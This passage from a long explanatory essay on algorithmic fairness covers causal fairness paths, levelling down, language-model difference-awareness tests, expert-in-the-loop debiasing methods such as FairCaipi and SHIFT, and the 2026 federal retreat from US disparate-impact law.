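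*PopResume* (2026) applies the approach to AI systems that screen résumés. Because the four-fifths rule can reveal a disparity but not its cause, the paper sorts the attributes that carry a protected characteristic's influence into business necessity and "redlining", the use of a seemingly neutral attribute to exclude a group. Kilbertus and colleagues had considered judging every path individually and called it "tedious in practice". They preferred to mark variables, which is quicker but can't separate a good path through a variable from a bad one.

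### When removing a dependence does harm

A rule against using sex in defendants' risk scores can disadvantage women. Women are generally rearrested less often than men with similar records, so leaving sex out tends to overstate their risk. In a hypothetical court, 80% of defendants are men, and among people with a certain record, 40% of the men and 25% of the women are rearrested. A score that ignores sex would give all of them 37%. A judge who detains anyone above 30% would detain every one of these women, although their actual risk is below that threshold. Requiring equal detention rates for men and women would not help them either. However, this argument depends on using rearrest to measure risk, and rearrest partly reflects policing.

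A second harm is levelling down, in which a decision-maker reaches equality by treating the better-off group worse without helping anyone else. Parity permits this. A lender that approved every good risk in the German Credit data and no one else could equalise its approval rates by turning away 52 men who would have repaid, without giving a loan to any more women.

Equalized odds can have the same effect, even though it allows some dependence. Hardt and colleagues show how to enforce it by adjusting a finished model's outputs, and they note that the adjusted model performs only as well as the original did for its worst-served group. Suppose a lender's model approves 90% of the men who would repay but only 70% of the women who would, and 10% of those who would default in both groups. To match the women's figures, the lender would have to randomly refuse 22.5% of the men the model approved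 and randomly approve 2.5% of the men it refused. Decisions about women would not change. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a lender that loses money on men has a reason to collect better information about women, but this works only if such information is available at a price the lender will pay.

Methods that remove the direct influence of a protected attribute can also shift that influence to other features. *Towards Explainable and Fair Supervised Learning* found, on both synthetic and real data, that leading methods sometimes changed the influence of features associated with the protected attribute, an effect it calls induced indirect discrimination.

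Language models provide a different kind of evidence, because people ask them about groups as well as using them to make decisions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for these models and found that 32 reward models for ignoring group differences. Only three both specified what they were testing and required a model to recognise a difference. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote eight tests of 2,000 questions each. The right answer treats two groups differently in half the questions and alike in the rest. One question asks whether a clothing store that bans headwear might refuse to allow a baseball cap or a hijab at an interview. The answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religion.

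Their main metric, difference awareness, is the share of correct answers on the questions where groups should be treated differently. Random guessing among the three options scores one-third, and a model that always treats groups alike scores zero. A companion metric, contextual awareness, penalises models that differentiate where they shouldn't. Across ten models, Wang and colleagues found that existing methods for reducing bias could lower difference awareness. One such method, moral self-correction, could do so even on questions with a factually correct answer.

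The tests include descriptive questions, which have reasonably objective answers, and normative ones, whose answers depend on stated values. One of the four normative tests is about whether more effort should go into recruiting particular groups into an occupation. Someone who rejects the values behind that test could reasonably disregard a low score. The descriptive tests are harder to dismiss, and for the legal one, an author with legal training drew the material from case law by hand.

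An October 2026 reply, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, proposes that models often do know the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. Having the model identify any relevant difference before deciding significantly outperformed one-stage prompting on four benchmarks and ten models. Both findings suggest that equal treatment can be a shortcut that replaces judgement, though answering quiz questions differs from deciding on loans.

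### Two causal stories with the same data

Anything that depends on causal paths requires a causal graph, which generally can't be inferred from the data. The proof by Hardt and colleagues uses two cases that give the same result on any test based on group, outcome and score.

In the first case, an insurer knows each customer's driving record and the language spoken at home, which reveals the customer's group. The groups differ in how often they have good outcomes, and their driving records differ only because of that. The most accurate score combines the driving record with group membership, which looks like profiling. In the second case, a lender knows each applicant's wealth. Group influences wealth, but wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, so the most accurate score uses only wealth.

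To make the two match, let the group A be −1 or +1, equally often, and let the outcome Y be +1 (good) or −1 (bad). In the insurance case, the chance of a good outcome is 1/(1 + e^(−2A)), or about 88% in one group and 12% in the other. The driving record D equals Y plus random noise from a standard bell curve. Before looking at the record, the log-odds of a good outcome are 2A. The record adds 2D. The most accurate score is therefore

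R = A + D, with P(good outcome) = 1/(1 + e^(−2R)).

Once R is known, knowing the group doesn't help the insurer predict the outcome. If wealth, W, has the same distribution in each group of the second case as R has in the first, and the chance of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−2W)), then every combination of group, outcome and score is equally common in both cases. Access to the inputs barely helps to distinguish the cases, because one dataset could contain all three inputs, with W = A + D in every row, and still fit either.

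The difference between the stories matters when someone tries to correct the score. Equalized odds requires subtracting A in both cases. For the insurer, this leaves the driving record, as most people would want. For the lender, it leaves wealth minus group, so an applicant from the richer group needs two more units of wealth to get the same score as one from the poorer group. Some people would welcome that as compensation, but they would have to defend it on those grounds.

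Kilbertus and colleagues extend the result by showing that, even when people have already agreed which variables are resolving, no criterion based on the observed data can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. A known workaround is to assume that variables never look independent merely because separate influences happen to cancel out, which allows data to rule out some graphs. But the construction by Hardt and colleagues violates this assumption, and Kilbertus and colleagues argue that violations arise naturally when developers design predictors.

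Causal knowledge therefore has to come from outside the records, such as from an experiment or from someone who knows how the data arose. "Background knowledge" extracted from the same data is no substitute. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove that when background knowledge makes one input a proxy for another, two models can agree about every real person although only one of them counts as biased by the usual definition. Their example uses a rule learned from the German Credit data, that no woman who borrows for a car is single. They infer from this rule that a decision based partly on being single and wanting a car applies only to men. But the uncorrected version of the dataset contains no single women, because of the faulty coding of sex and marital status. The rule is probably a result of that coding, as a person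 familiar with the bank's records could have told them.

The proof supports giving domain experts a role in answering the factual question, but it does not show that they should answer the normative one. Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, leave both questions to "the law or domain experts". Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) say only that the choice of method is often a policy matter and that data scientists should not make that choice. They want data scientists to make the discrimination more transparent for policymakers and legal scholars.

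### Explanations that discrimination produced

Opponents object that an explanatory attribute may itself be a product of discrimination. Women may work part-time because employers won't give them full-time jobs. *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013) describes education as a "gender-neutral" explanation for a gap in hiring, but it is hardly neutral if schools steered girls away from the subjects that employers want. Bickel and colleagues had made the same point about their own result. They concluded that Berkeley's admissions committees were fair on the whole, but that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards more crowded and less well-funded fields.

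Under the formula for explained difference, discrimination elsewhere can even make a lender look less discriminatory. Suppose employers become more hostile to women, and the share of women in full-time work falls from 40% to 20%. The lender changes nothing, but its approval rate for women falls to 54%, so the gap between men and women grows from 13 points to 17. The explained part rises from 7.5 to 12.5 points, and the unexplained part shrinks from 5.5 to 4.5. By this measure the lender now discriminates less, because fewer women are in full-time work, where it marks them down. Žliobaitė and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all the bad discrimination in the historical data came from direct use of the protected attribute.

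One reply is that a fair remedy depends on where the discrimination happened. Bickel and colleagues found that the Berkeley departments requiring more mathematics tended to be easier to enter, and that women often lacked the preparation to apply to them. Changing the admissions committees' decisions would not have given anyone that preparation. The researchers suggested that the university use its influence to equalise the preparation of girls and boys at school. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, likewise argue that whether a bias originates in the decision system or mirrors social inequality greatly affects how to respond. This is a good reason to measure the explained and unexplained parts of a gap separately, but a weaker reason to leave the explained part alone, since every institution in a sequence could pass its own test while the people at the end of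 it remained just as badly off. The university also had some control over how many places each department could offer, so it could influence some of what happened before the committees met.

Defenders can also reject a tainted attribute. Žliobaitė and colleagues mention a consultancy firm that screened out job candidates with criminal records, which correlated with race. A court considered convictions irrelevant to the screening and found the practice discriminatory. Other attributes are only partly tainted. A postcode may reveal race but also indicate property prices, which are relevant to a mortgage. The lender could record the prices and drop the postcode, but the prices may themselves reflect earlier segregation. If any trace of past injustice disqualifies an attribute, few will remain, and the view becomes hard to distinguish from the demand to remove every dependence. But if past injustice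 is never grounds for rejecting an attribute, the lender can justify using almost anything that predicts repayment.

Someone has to draw the line between these extremes, and Žliobaitė and colleagues are inconsistent about who should. They explicitly assume that the law or a domain expert names the explanatory attributes. They leave it to lawyers to determine whether the column that contains "husband" and "wife" is acceptable. But they consult neither the law nor an expert about age and working hours, and call both "perfectly valid" reasons for a difference in income based on their own intuition, although many laws make age a protected attribute.

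## The view that domain experts should decide

Žliobaitė and colleagues accepted age and working hours as explanations for an income gap because both seemed reasonable to them. They are computer scientists, and a labour economist or a personnel manager might have disagreed. Some researchers would therefore leave such judgements to domain experts. Heidrich and colleagues argue for this and propose a method, FairCaipi. A loan officer inspects a model's reasons, and a program turns each objection into new training data.

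### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that some dependence on a protected attribute is legitimate. If none were, developers could remove all of it, and nobody would need to judge which correlations are unwanted. The examples of Berkeley's departments and the difference in working hours support this claim well, but they won't persuade someone who wants parity regardless of what causes a gap.

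The case for domain experts also depends on what counts as proper varying with the context. If it didn't, a legislator could write one list for everybody. Heidrich and colleagues criticize most methods for treating fairness as "context-free". They cite a 1985 study in which employees had to divide company benefits among colleagues, and Indians thought it fair to divide them by need while Americans thought it fair to divide them by merit. Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness* that an explanation showing that a model uses gender or race provides little information about its fairness, because these attributes correlate with other inputs and their meaning depends on the use case.

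Proponents also argue that experts know the context. A loan officer knows which temporary contracts usually lead to another job, and a physician knows which combinations of measurements are plausible. *Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli et al., 2022) quotes an officer who had worked for two years in a small-town branch and thought his knowledge of customers gave him "soft information" that a system lacked.

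This is good evidence that experts can help with the factual question, but weaker evidence that they can help with the normative one. The study of Indian and American employees is about a difference in values, and people don't learn from credit training whether need or merit should count. A loan officer may well know what people in her town consider fair, but her customers know this too.

The argument also requires that experts can see the model's reasoning and that their verdicts can change the model, not only individual decisions. Feature attribution is meant to show that reasoning, though how much of a dependence it reveals is a separate question.

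Even if all these claims are true, they show only that experts have something to contribute. To conclude that experts should have the final say, one must also assume that whoever best understands how an input relates to the outcome should decide whether it may be used.

### Correcting a model's reasons

In ordinary interactive learning, a person supplies only the right answer, so they cannot correct a model that reaches the right answer for a bad reason, as when it refuses the biology student because of her sex. In explanatory interactive learning, the person can also correct the model's explanation.

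Teso and Kersting introduced CAIPI, one of the best-known methods, in 2019. If a prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If it is right for the right reasons, the person does nothing. If it is right for the wrong reasons, the person marks the inputs that should have determined the prediction.

CAIPI turns that last kind of correction into "counterexamples", altered copies of the case. If an officer agrees with a refusal but thinks that only the applicant's savings and employment should have mattered, the program makes copies with the same savings, employment and refusal, but with random values for age, sex and housing. Age, sex and housing do not predict the refusal in these copies, so a model retrained with them is less likely to use those inputs. The rest of the data can still outweigh the copies.

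Another method, called "right for the right reasons" or RRR, changes the goal of training instead of the data. In simplified form, the model minimises

loss = prediction error + λ × sensitivity to the inputs marked irrelevant,

where sensitivity measures how much a small change in those inputs would change the prediction, and λ sets the size of the penalty. RRR requires a model for which developers can calculate that sensitivity, such as a neural network. Counterexamples work with any model that learns from data.

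### One round of FairCaipi

FairCaipi adapts CAIPI to fairness. Each round of the version that Heidrich and colleagues designed for human users has these steps:

1. The program trains a model on the labelled loans and shows the expert five fairness metrics, including demographic parity and equalized odds.
2. It scores the unlabelled applications and picks the one closest to the cut-off of 0.5, where the model is least certain.
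3. The expert supplies the correct label. If the model got it wrong, the program adds the case to the training data with the correct label.
4. If the model got it right, the program shows every input whose SHAP contribution exceeds 0.005 in either direction, and the expert says whether the explanation is biased.
5. The program adds the case to the training data. If the expert found bias, it also adds a counterexample with a different value for the protected attribute and everything else unchanged.
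6. The program retrains the model, recalculates the metrics and notifies the expert if a correction, or the lack of one, made them worse.

Suppose the borrower who scored exactly 0.5, partly because she is female, did default. If the expert objects to the explanation, the program adds her record and a copy that describes a man with the same account, job and loan. Both records are labelled bad risks, so together they don't link sex to default.

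The expert has a narrower task in FairCaipi than in CAIPI, where users say which inputs ought to decide the case. A FairCaipi user says only whether the protected attribute improperly influenced the decision. An officer who thought short employment was an unfair reason to refuse this borrower could not record that.

### The test on the German loans

Heidrich and colleagues tested the method on the German Credit data. They treated 550 loans as labelled and 150 as unlabelled, and kept 300 for testing. In 100 rounds, the program corrected about 35 labels and 30 explanations and left about 35 cases unchanged. By the end, the training set had about 680 records, about 4% of them counterexamples.

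The table shows the results as gaps in percentage points, all of them to women's disadvantage:

| Gap between men and women | No correction | FairCaipi | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated a good risk (demographic parity) | 8.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Rated a good risk, among actual good risks | 5.1 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| Rated a good risk, among actual bad risks | 26.2 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| Equalized odds (average of the two rows above) | 15.7 | 9.1 | 18.2 |

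FairCaipi halved the parity gap and reduced the gap in equalized odds by about two-fifths. Its accuracy was 76%, compared with 73% for the uncorrected model and 72% for reweighing. Heidrich and colleagues conclude that their method beats reweighing on everything except parity, which reweighing is designed to improve.

However, the zero for reweighing is hard to reconcile with the figures below it. The reweighed model rated women good less often than men both among those who repaid and among those who defaulted. If 70% of each sex in the test set were good risks, women's overall rate would be lower by

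0.7 × 12.4 + 0.3 × 24.0 = 15.9 points.

The same calculation gives 11.5 points for the uncorrected model and 6.6 for FairCaipi, fairly close to the 8.9 and 4.5 in the table. The 15.9 points for reweighing could fall to zero only if the women in the test set were far better risks than the men. Perhaps the zero describes the reweighted training data, where parity holds by construction, rather than the model's predictions. If so, FairCaipi did best on parity too. But reweighing would then have done worse than no correction, which is odd enough that someone should repeat the comparison.

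The test set is also small. If it resembled the whole file, it contained about 33 women with bad loans, so changing one woman's rating would move the third row by 3 points. The gain in accuracy is nine loans out of 300, but Heidrich and colleagues elsewhere give the starting accuracy as 75%, which would make the gain three loans. They report no run that added the same 100 labelled cases without correcting any explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data. They also list each metric's best value from any round, and most are close to zero, but a bank using the method wouldn't know which round to stop at, and different metrics may have reached their best values in different rounds.

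Slany, one of the method's designers, later studied counterexamples more generally in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2025). He found that they make a random forest's decision process more likely to change, but that the change does not always improve its predictions. Filtering out counterexamples based on unusual cases helped. He also describes "catastrophic feedback forgetting", in which a person's corrections carry too little weight to affect the finished model's predictions. This could easily happen when an expert's objections make up 4% of the training data.

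### An expert with one rule

No loan officer took part in the test. The program took the correct labels from the dataset and applied a fixed rule to the explanations. It counted an explanation as biased if the model had rated a woman a bad risk, or a man a good risk, and sex had contributed more than 0.005 to the score. The rule uses only the size of the contribution, so applied literally it would count the explanation for a woman rated a bad risk as biased even if being female had improved her score.

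The test therefore shows that consistently objecting to the direct use of sex can reduce that use. It can't show that experts distinguish proper from improper dependence on sex, because under the rule, sex is never an acceptable reason for the outcomes checked. Heidrich and colleagues acknowledge that FairCaipi needs no human feedback when the program has all the labels. A developer who only wanted to stop the model from using sex could have written the same rule without consulting a bank.

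The column for sex in these data puts some single men in the same category as women. The rule could not detect this, but a real expert who had worked with the bank's forms might have pointed it out before anyone used that column to correct 30 explanations.

The rule also doesn't account for proxies. Heidrich and colleagues expect FairCaipi to fail when the bias is indirect, because the explanation may not include the protected attribute. Many lenders are not allowed to use sex at all. Without that column, the rule would never flag an explanation as biased, and the program would make no fairness corrections, however much the model relied on proxies.

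Deck and colleagues discuss a harder case of this kind, the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending. Its most predictive inputs, age and the number of previous crimes, both correlate strongly with race. A criminal justice expert who saw these inputs in an explanation would have to decide how far each is a proper reason for the prediction. FairCaipi could not use the expert's answer. Changing the defendant's race in a copy would have little effect on a model that doesn't use race, and randomising the number of previous crimes, as CAIPI would, would also discard any legitimate information it carries about risk. Heidrich and colleagues suggest showing experts a diagram of how the inputs influence one another, but they leave open how to turn comments on the diagram into counterexamples.

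The notices at the end of each round create a different problem. Heidrich and colleagues object to fixed metrics because they leave out context, yet their program uses five fixed metrics to detect what they call "human bias". Suppose an officer decides that a gap arising from full-time work is proper and leaves it alone. If demographic parity worsens, the program notifies her that she may be biased. She can ignore the notice, and knowing the consequences of her choices is useful. But calling her choice a bias assumes that the metric is right and the expert wrong, when the expert was consulted because the metric might be wrong. Some notices will be unavoidable because two of the five metrics, demographic parity and predictive parity, generally conflict.

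### Better reasons without fairer results

Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether correcting a model's reasons makes its results fairer in a different setting, the classification of photographs. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, they trained models to label the person in a photograph as male or female. Gender is the output here, not a protected input, and the unwanted correlations are with the surroundings, such as a kitchen or a sports field.

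They collected 1,830 photographs, half of women and half of men, and compared CAIPI, RRR and a combination of the two in 22 configurations. CAIPI's counterexamples kept the person and distorted the background, while RRR penalised the model for relying on the background. As with FairCaipi, no user took part. The feedback came from outlines of the people supplied with the photographs, and everything inside an outline counted as relevant. That included clothes, so this feedback could not correct a model that recognised women by their dresses.

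The corrections often reduced the share of weight that the model's explanations placed on the background, from 74% before any correction to 49% in the best configuration. Accuracy usually fell. It rose in only two of the 22 configurations, and the larger rise, from 74.6% to 75.4%, amounts to one or two test images.

Fairness improved much less clearly. Satriani and colleagues measured it by how evenly the errors were split between men and women. Women accounted for 53.8% of the errors in the original model and 53.3% in the configuration that relied least on the background. The most even split, with 48.7% of the errors on women, came from a configuration that relied on the background more than the original model did. So in this experiment, relying less on the background did not necessarily make the split more even.

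Satriani and colleagues highlight a configuration in which women's share of the errors fell to 52.0%, but its accuracy was only 66.1%. Per 100 photographs, errors on women rose from about 14 to 18 and errors on men from about 12 to 16. The errors were split slightly more evenly but increased for both groups, much like the levelling down that critics of parity complain about.

The study also casts some doubt on how FairCaipi chooses cases. FairCaipi shows the expert the cases where the model's confidence is lowest, but Satriani and colleagues found that feedback on correct predictions made with high confidence usually worked better. A lender's model might refuse some women because of their sex with high confidence, and an expert who saw only borderline cases would never see those refusals.

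### Switching off features inside a language model

FairCaipi and CAIPI influence a model through its training data, but a person can also intervene in the model directly. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which someone inspects the internal features a classifier uses and switches off the irrelevant ones.

They tested it on short professional biographies, using a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier could therefore get every answer right by learning gender, profession or a mixture, and no one could tell from the labels which it had learned. Reweighing could not help, because there were no female professors or male nurses to give more weight to.

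The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The numbers inside such a model are hard to interpret one by one, so Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break the numbers down into more recognisable parts:

internal state = sum of (strength × direction) over all features + constant + error.

Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a single recognisable thing, such as feminine pronouns. To find the ones that mattered, Marks and colleagues estimated how much the classifier's performance would change if they set each feature to zero. This left 67 features. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most strongly and looked at which words it made more or less likely. From this, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession and switched them off.

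They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| | Profession correct | Output matches gender | Profession correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

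Predictions that matched gender 50% of the time would be no better than chance. The original classifier had mostly learned gender, and the edited one had mostly learned profession. After further training on the same one-sided data, the edited classifier did about as well overall as one trained on balanced examples. Marks and colleagues also used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Switching those off gave the same overall accuracy as switching off the features humans chose, but accuracy in the worst group was only 62.9%.

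This supports human judgement more strongly than the test of FairCaipi does. In the training data, words about caring for patients were as closely associated with women as feminine pronouns were, but only the words about care are relevant to being a nurse. A person who understood the words could make that distinction, which no statistic calculated from the labels could have done.

However, the researchers made the judgements, not recruiters or nurses. They had designed the test, so they knew that gender was the signal to remove, although SHIFT is supposed to work without that knowledge. The task also defined gender as irrelevant, so they did not have to decide what was fair, only recognise which features related to profession.

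SHIFT also depends on the quality of the autoencoders, whose errors accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the model's internal state. Marks and colleagues tried applying the method to the model's neurons, its raw units, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also describes an almost fully automatic way to find thousands of such sets of features. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review from July 2026, still describes choosing which features to remove as a manual step.

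### Health workers and synthetic patients

In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025) asked 35 healthcare experts, including physicians and nurses, to improve a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. The model was trained on 4,303 patient records, with few from some groups. An interface showed each group's representation rate, which is its size divided by the size of the largest group for the same variable. For example, if there were 500 mild cases and 150 moderate ones, the rate for moderate cases would be 0.3.

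Participants chose which patient groups needed more records, and a program generated artificial ones. Such programs can produce impossible records, such as a patient who is both underweight and obese. Participants edited or deleted implausible records and then retrained the model. They had half an hour and could repeat the process.

Of the 35 participants, 31 improved the representation of scarce groups. The model began with 93% accuracy, which rose for 24 participants, by 2.1% on average, and fell for none. On average, the participants' models were 1.3% more accurate than one produced by an automated search for the best representation. Those who raised accuracy made at least 28% more edits to diagnostic measurements than the others, though they did not try more edits overall. That fits the idea that medical knowledge helped. But the study had no comparison group of people without medical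 training, so some of the benefit may have come from careful checking that anyone could do.

The participants' edits also strengthened the correlations between inputs, which the interface counted as a loss of data quality. The health workers disagreed. One explained that real diabetes patients tend to have both a high body mass index and raised blood pressure, so the two should be correlated. This is the best example in these studies of experts defending a correlation that an automatic check had marked as a fault. But experts' confidence can also distort the data. Another participant corrected records that combined a very low body mass index with very high blood pressure. Some thin people do have high blood pressure, and an expert who removed them all would make the data fit textbook cases more closely but represent the population less accurately.

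Bhattacharya and colleagues asked the participants to raise representation without losing accuracy or data quality. They did not require them to decide which correlations with sex or age the model should be allowed to use. Some participants objected even to the goal they were given. One thought it unrealistic to expect every category to be balanced and wanted to choose the ones that mattered. She was claiming that fairness depends on context, and she was applying that claim to a metric that she had been told in the interface to maximise.

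### Loan officers at an Italian bank

Nakao and colleagues came closer to the normative question by asking six loan officers and six data scientists from an Italian bank what would make loan decisions fair. The two groups met separately in two rounds of workshops in 2020, and both examined 1,000 real applications with 26 inputs each.

The officers distinguished between correlations. Both groups considered it unfair for a model to use gender or citizenship. Age was more controversial. Officers pointed out that young applicants often have no credit history and that long repayment terms are riskier with older applicants. They used their knowledge of lending to explain why a correlation with a protected attribute might be acceptable, as one would expect from the argument for expert review.

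The officers did not always agree. One noticed that the bank rejected non-nationals more often and called the difference "not so small". Another thought there was "nothing unusual" about it, since nationals usually earn more. The second officer was offering income as an explanatory attribute. The data included household income, so the bank could have checked how much of the gap it explained. But the officer's experience gave him no special authority on whether income *should* excuse the gap.

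A data scientist stated the normative question most clearly. Looking at a diagram in which gender affected the result through the applicant's credit risk level, he said that one had to ask whether to accept that correlation. A loan officer looking at a similar diagram asked whether they could simply remove gender if they didn't want it. Despite knowing about loans, he made a common mistake about models, since deleting the gender column leaves its proxies in place.

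Nakao and colleagues then built an interface, FairHIL, and tested it in one-hour sessions with eight officers and nine data scientists. The interface showed how inputs were related, how approval rates varied between groups, and how similar applications had fared. Users could mark an input as unfair for later discussion, but the mark did not change the model. Although both groups found the interface useful, four of the eight officers had trouble with the idea of a "sensitive feature", and officers often took it to mean any input that mattered to the decision. A reviewer who misunderstands the term this way could object to the use of savings as readily as to the use of sex. Some officers also used the interface to confirm what they already believed. One said the diagram showed that age was more important than gender or citizenship, as he had thought, and called it "like a confirmation".

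The officers wanted a different kind of control from the one FairCaipi offers. They saw a model as support for their own decisions and cared most about individual applications, which suggests case-by-case oversight. The data scientists, by contrast, preferred to have people check the model before the bank adopted it.

The data scientists favoured fairness metrics that compare groups, while the loan officers mostly asked whether similar applicants got similar treatment, and above all whether the applicant could afford the loan. Half of those who tried FairHIL said they would use its tool for building their own measures, and they wanted one for affordability, so that anyone who could afford a loan would get it regardless of other characteristics. Nakao and colleagues point out that someone would still have to define affordability fairly.

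Nakao and colleagues let the data scientists choose among five standard fairness metrics but chose one for the officers, demographic parity, because it is simple and widely used. They call for urgent attention, within organisations and more widely, to who gets to decide which fairness measures apply.

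## The view that law and the people affected should decide

Legislatures normally decide what counts as discrimination by a bank, courts apply their rules, and voters can replace the legislators. Supporters of the fourth view would treat a model's correlations the same way. Loan officers and physicians would give evidence about what an input predicts, but judges, regulators or the people affected would decide whether the model may use it.

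### Expertise without authority

The main argument is that knowing a field doesn't settle disagreements about what is fair in it. The two officers at the Italian bank who differed over non-nationals' approval rates could have agreed on every figure about income and still disagreed on whether differences in income justify the gap, and more experience in lending would not have resolved that.

Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, most of whom work in the data and AI office of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, reach a similar conclusion in *Fair Enough?*. They list eight open questions about fair algorithms and consider most of them social choices, not technical ones. One question is what qualities an input must have for a business need to justify its use. Income usually correlates with gender, so a lender that uses it may put women at a disadvantage, but most legal systems allow this because the lender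 needs to know who can repay. Regoli and colleagues suggest that, in a delicate field such as recruitment, society could agree in advance to allow only certain inputs and accept whatever gaps result. That would be simpler than reviewing every model, but someone would still have to choose the inputs.

A loan officer also works for one of the parties. The bank loses money on a default, while a wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant. A judge has no stake in either outcome and must give reasons, and a higher court may publicly overturn the ruling. A loan officer answers to nobody outside the bank for marking a model's explanation as unbiased.

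These points count against letting experts make the final decision. They support only the claim that whoever decides such questions should be accountable to the people affected, and they don't show that judges or the public have better moral judgement than physicians.

### Business necessity in American law

Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a group, even if nobody intended that. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of employment liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, made jobs depend on a high school education or a general intelligence test. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees who were hired before the requirements took effect and didn't meet them continued to do their jobs satisfactorily.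 The Court found that neither requirement was significantly related to job performance and ruled against the company.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main statute on employment discrimination, in 1991. A claim now has three steps, which the Justice Department's legal advisers set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

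1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative.

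The causal models described earlier borrow their business necessity sets from the second step, but in a lawsuit a court decides what belongs there.

Experts matter most when an employer has to justify a test that has an adverse impact. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it. A validation study can show that scores correlate with performance at work, that the content of the test represents important parts of the job, or that the test measures a trait the job requires. To check content, test developers usually ask people who know the job, known as subject-matter experts, to list its tasks and judge whether the questions cover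 them. A police sergeant, for example, can confirm that a question tests something sergeants do, but nobody asks the sergeant to judge whether the test's effect on Black candidates is acceptable.

Courts can also find expert evidence inadequate. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill hired an industrial psychologist shortly before trial to show that its tests were related to the jobs. He spent half a day at the plant, and company officials then ran his study, which compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of their workers. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because no one could tell what the supervisors had been judging. To reach that decision, the Court had to know what the law required the psychologist to prove, but it did not need to know more than he did about paper mills.

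Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that disparate impact doctrine suits software that screens job applicants. Burrows says the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can't avoid that question by pointing out that the software learned the pattern by itself, so disparate impact fits machine learning better than a test of intent does.

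### The federal retreat

The Office of Legal Counsel set out the three steps in order to narrow them. In an opinion dated 9 June 2026, it concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of the law is unconstitutional because it pressures employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination. The Office also objected to the burden of validation, since the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with performance.

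The pressure on employers is a fair concern, because nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another. But under the proposed remedy, an employer would have to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements would be presumed job-related, although the Court rejected requirements of those kinds in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel reconciles this with *Griggs* by stressing signs of intentional discrimination in that case, such as Duke Power's racially segregated jobs.

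At the third step, the claimant's alternative would have to work just as well and cost no more. Kamiran and Calders' preferential sampling, for example, would probably fail this test because it made the model slightly less accurate. The opinion also treats neutral measures as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. On that reasoning, an employer might break the law by retraining a hiring model to reduce a racial gap.

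The opinion would also leave domain experts much less to do. Under the Guidelines, an employer with a gap in its results has to find out whether its test measures anything useful. If a court presumes that it does, the employer has little reason to check.

The opinion binds no court. It also does not amend Title VII or end private claims or claims under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But it fits a wider policy. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*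 (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that the Education Department had done the same. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Yet in June, two weeks after the Justice Department called the Guidelines unconstitutional, a White House office extended their record-keeping requirements to June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

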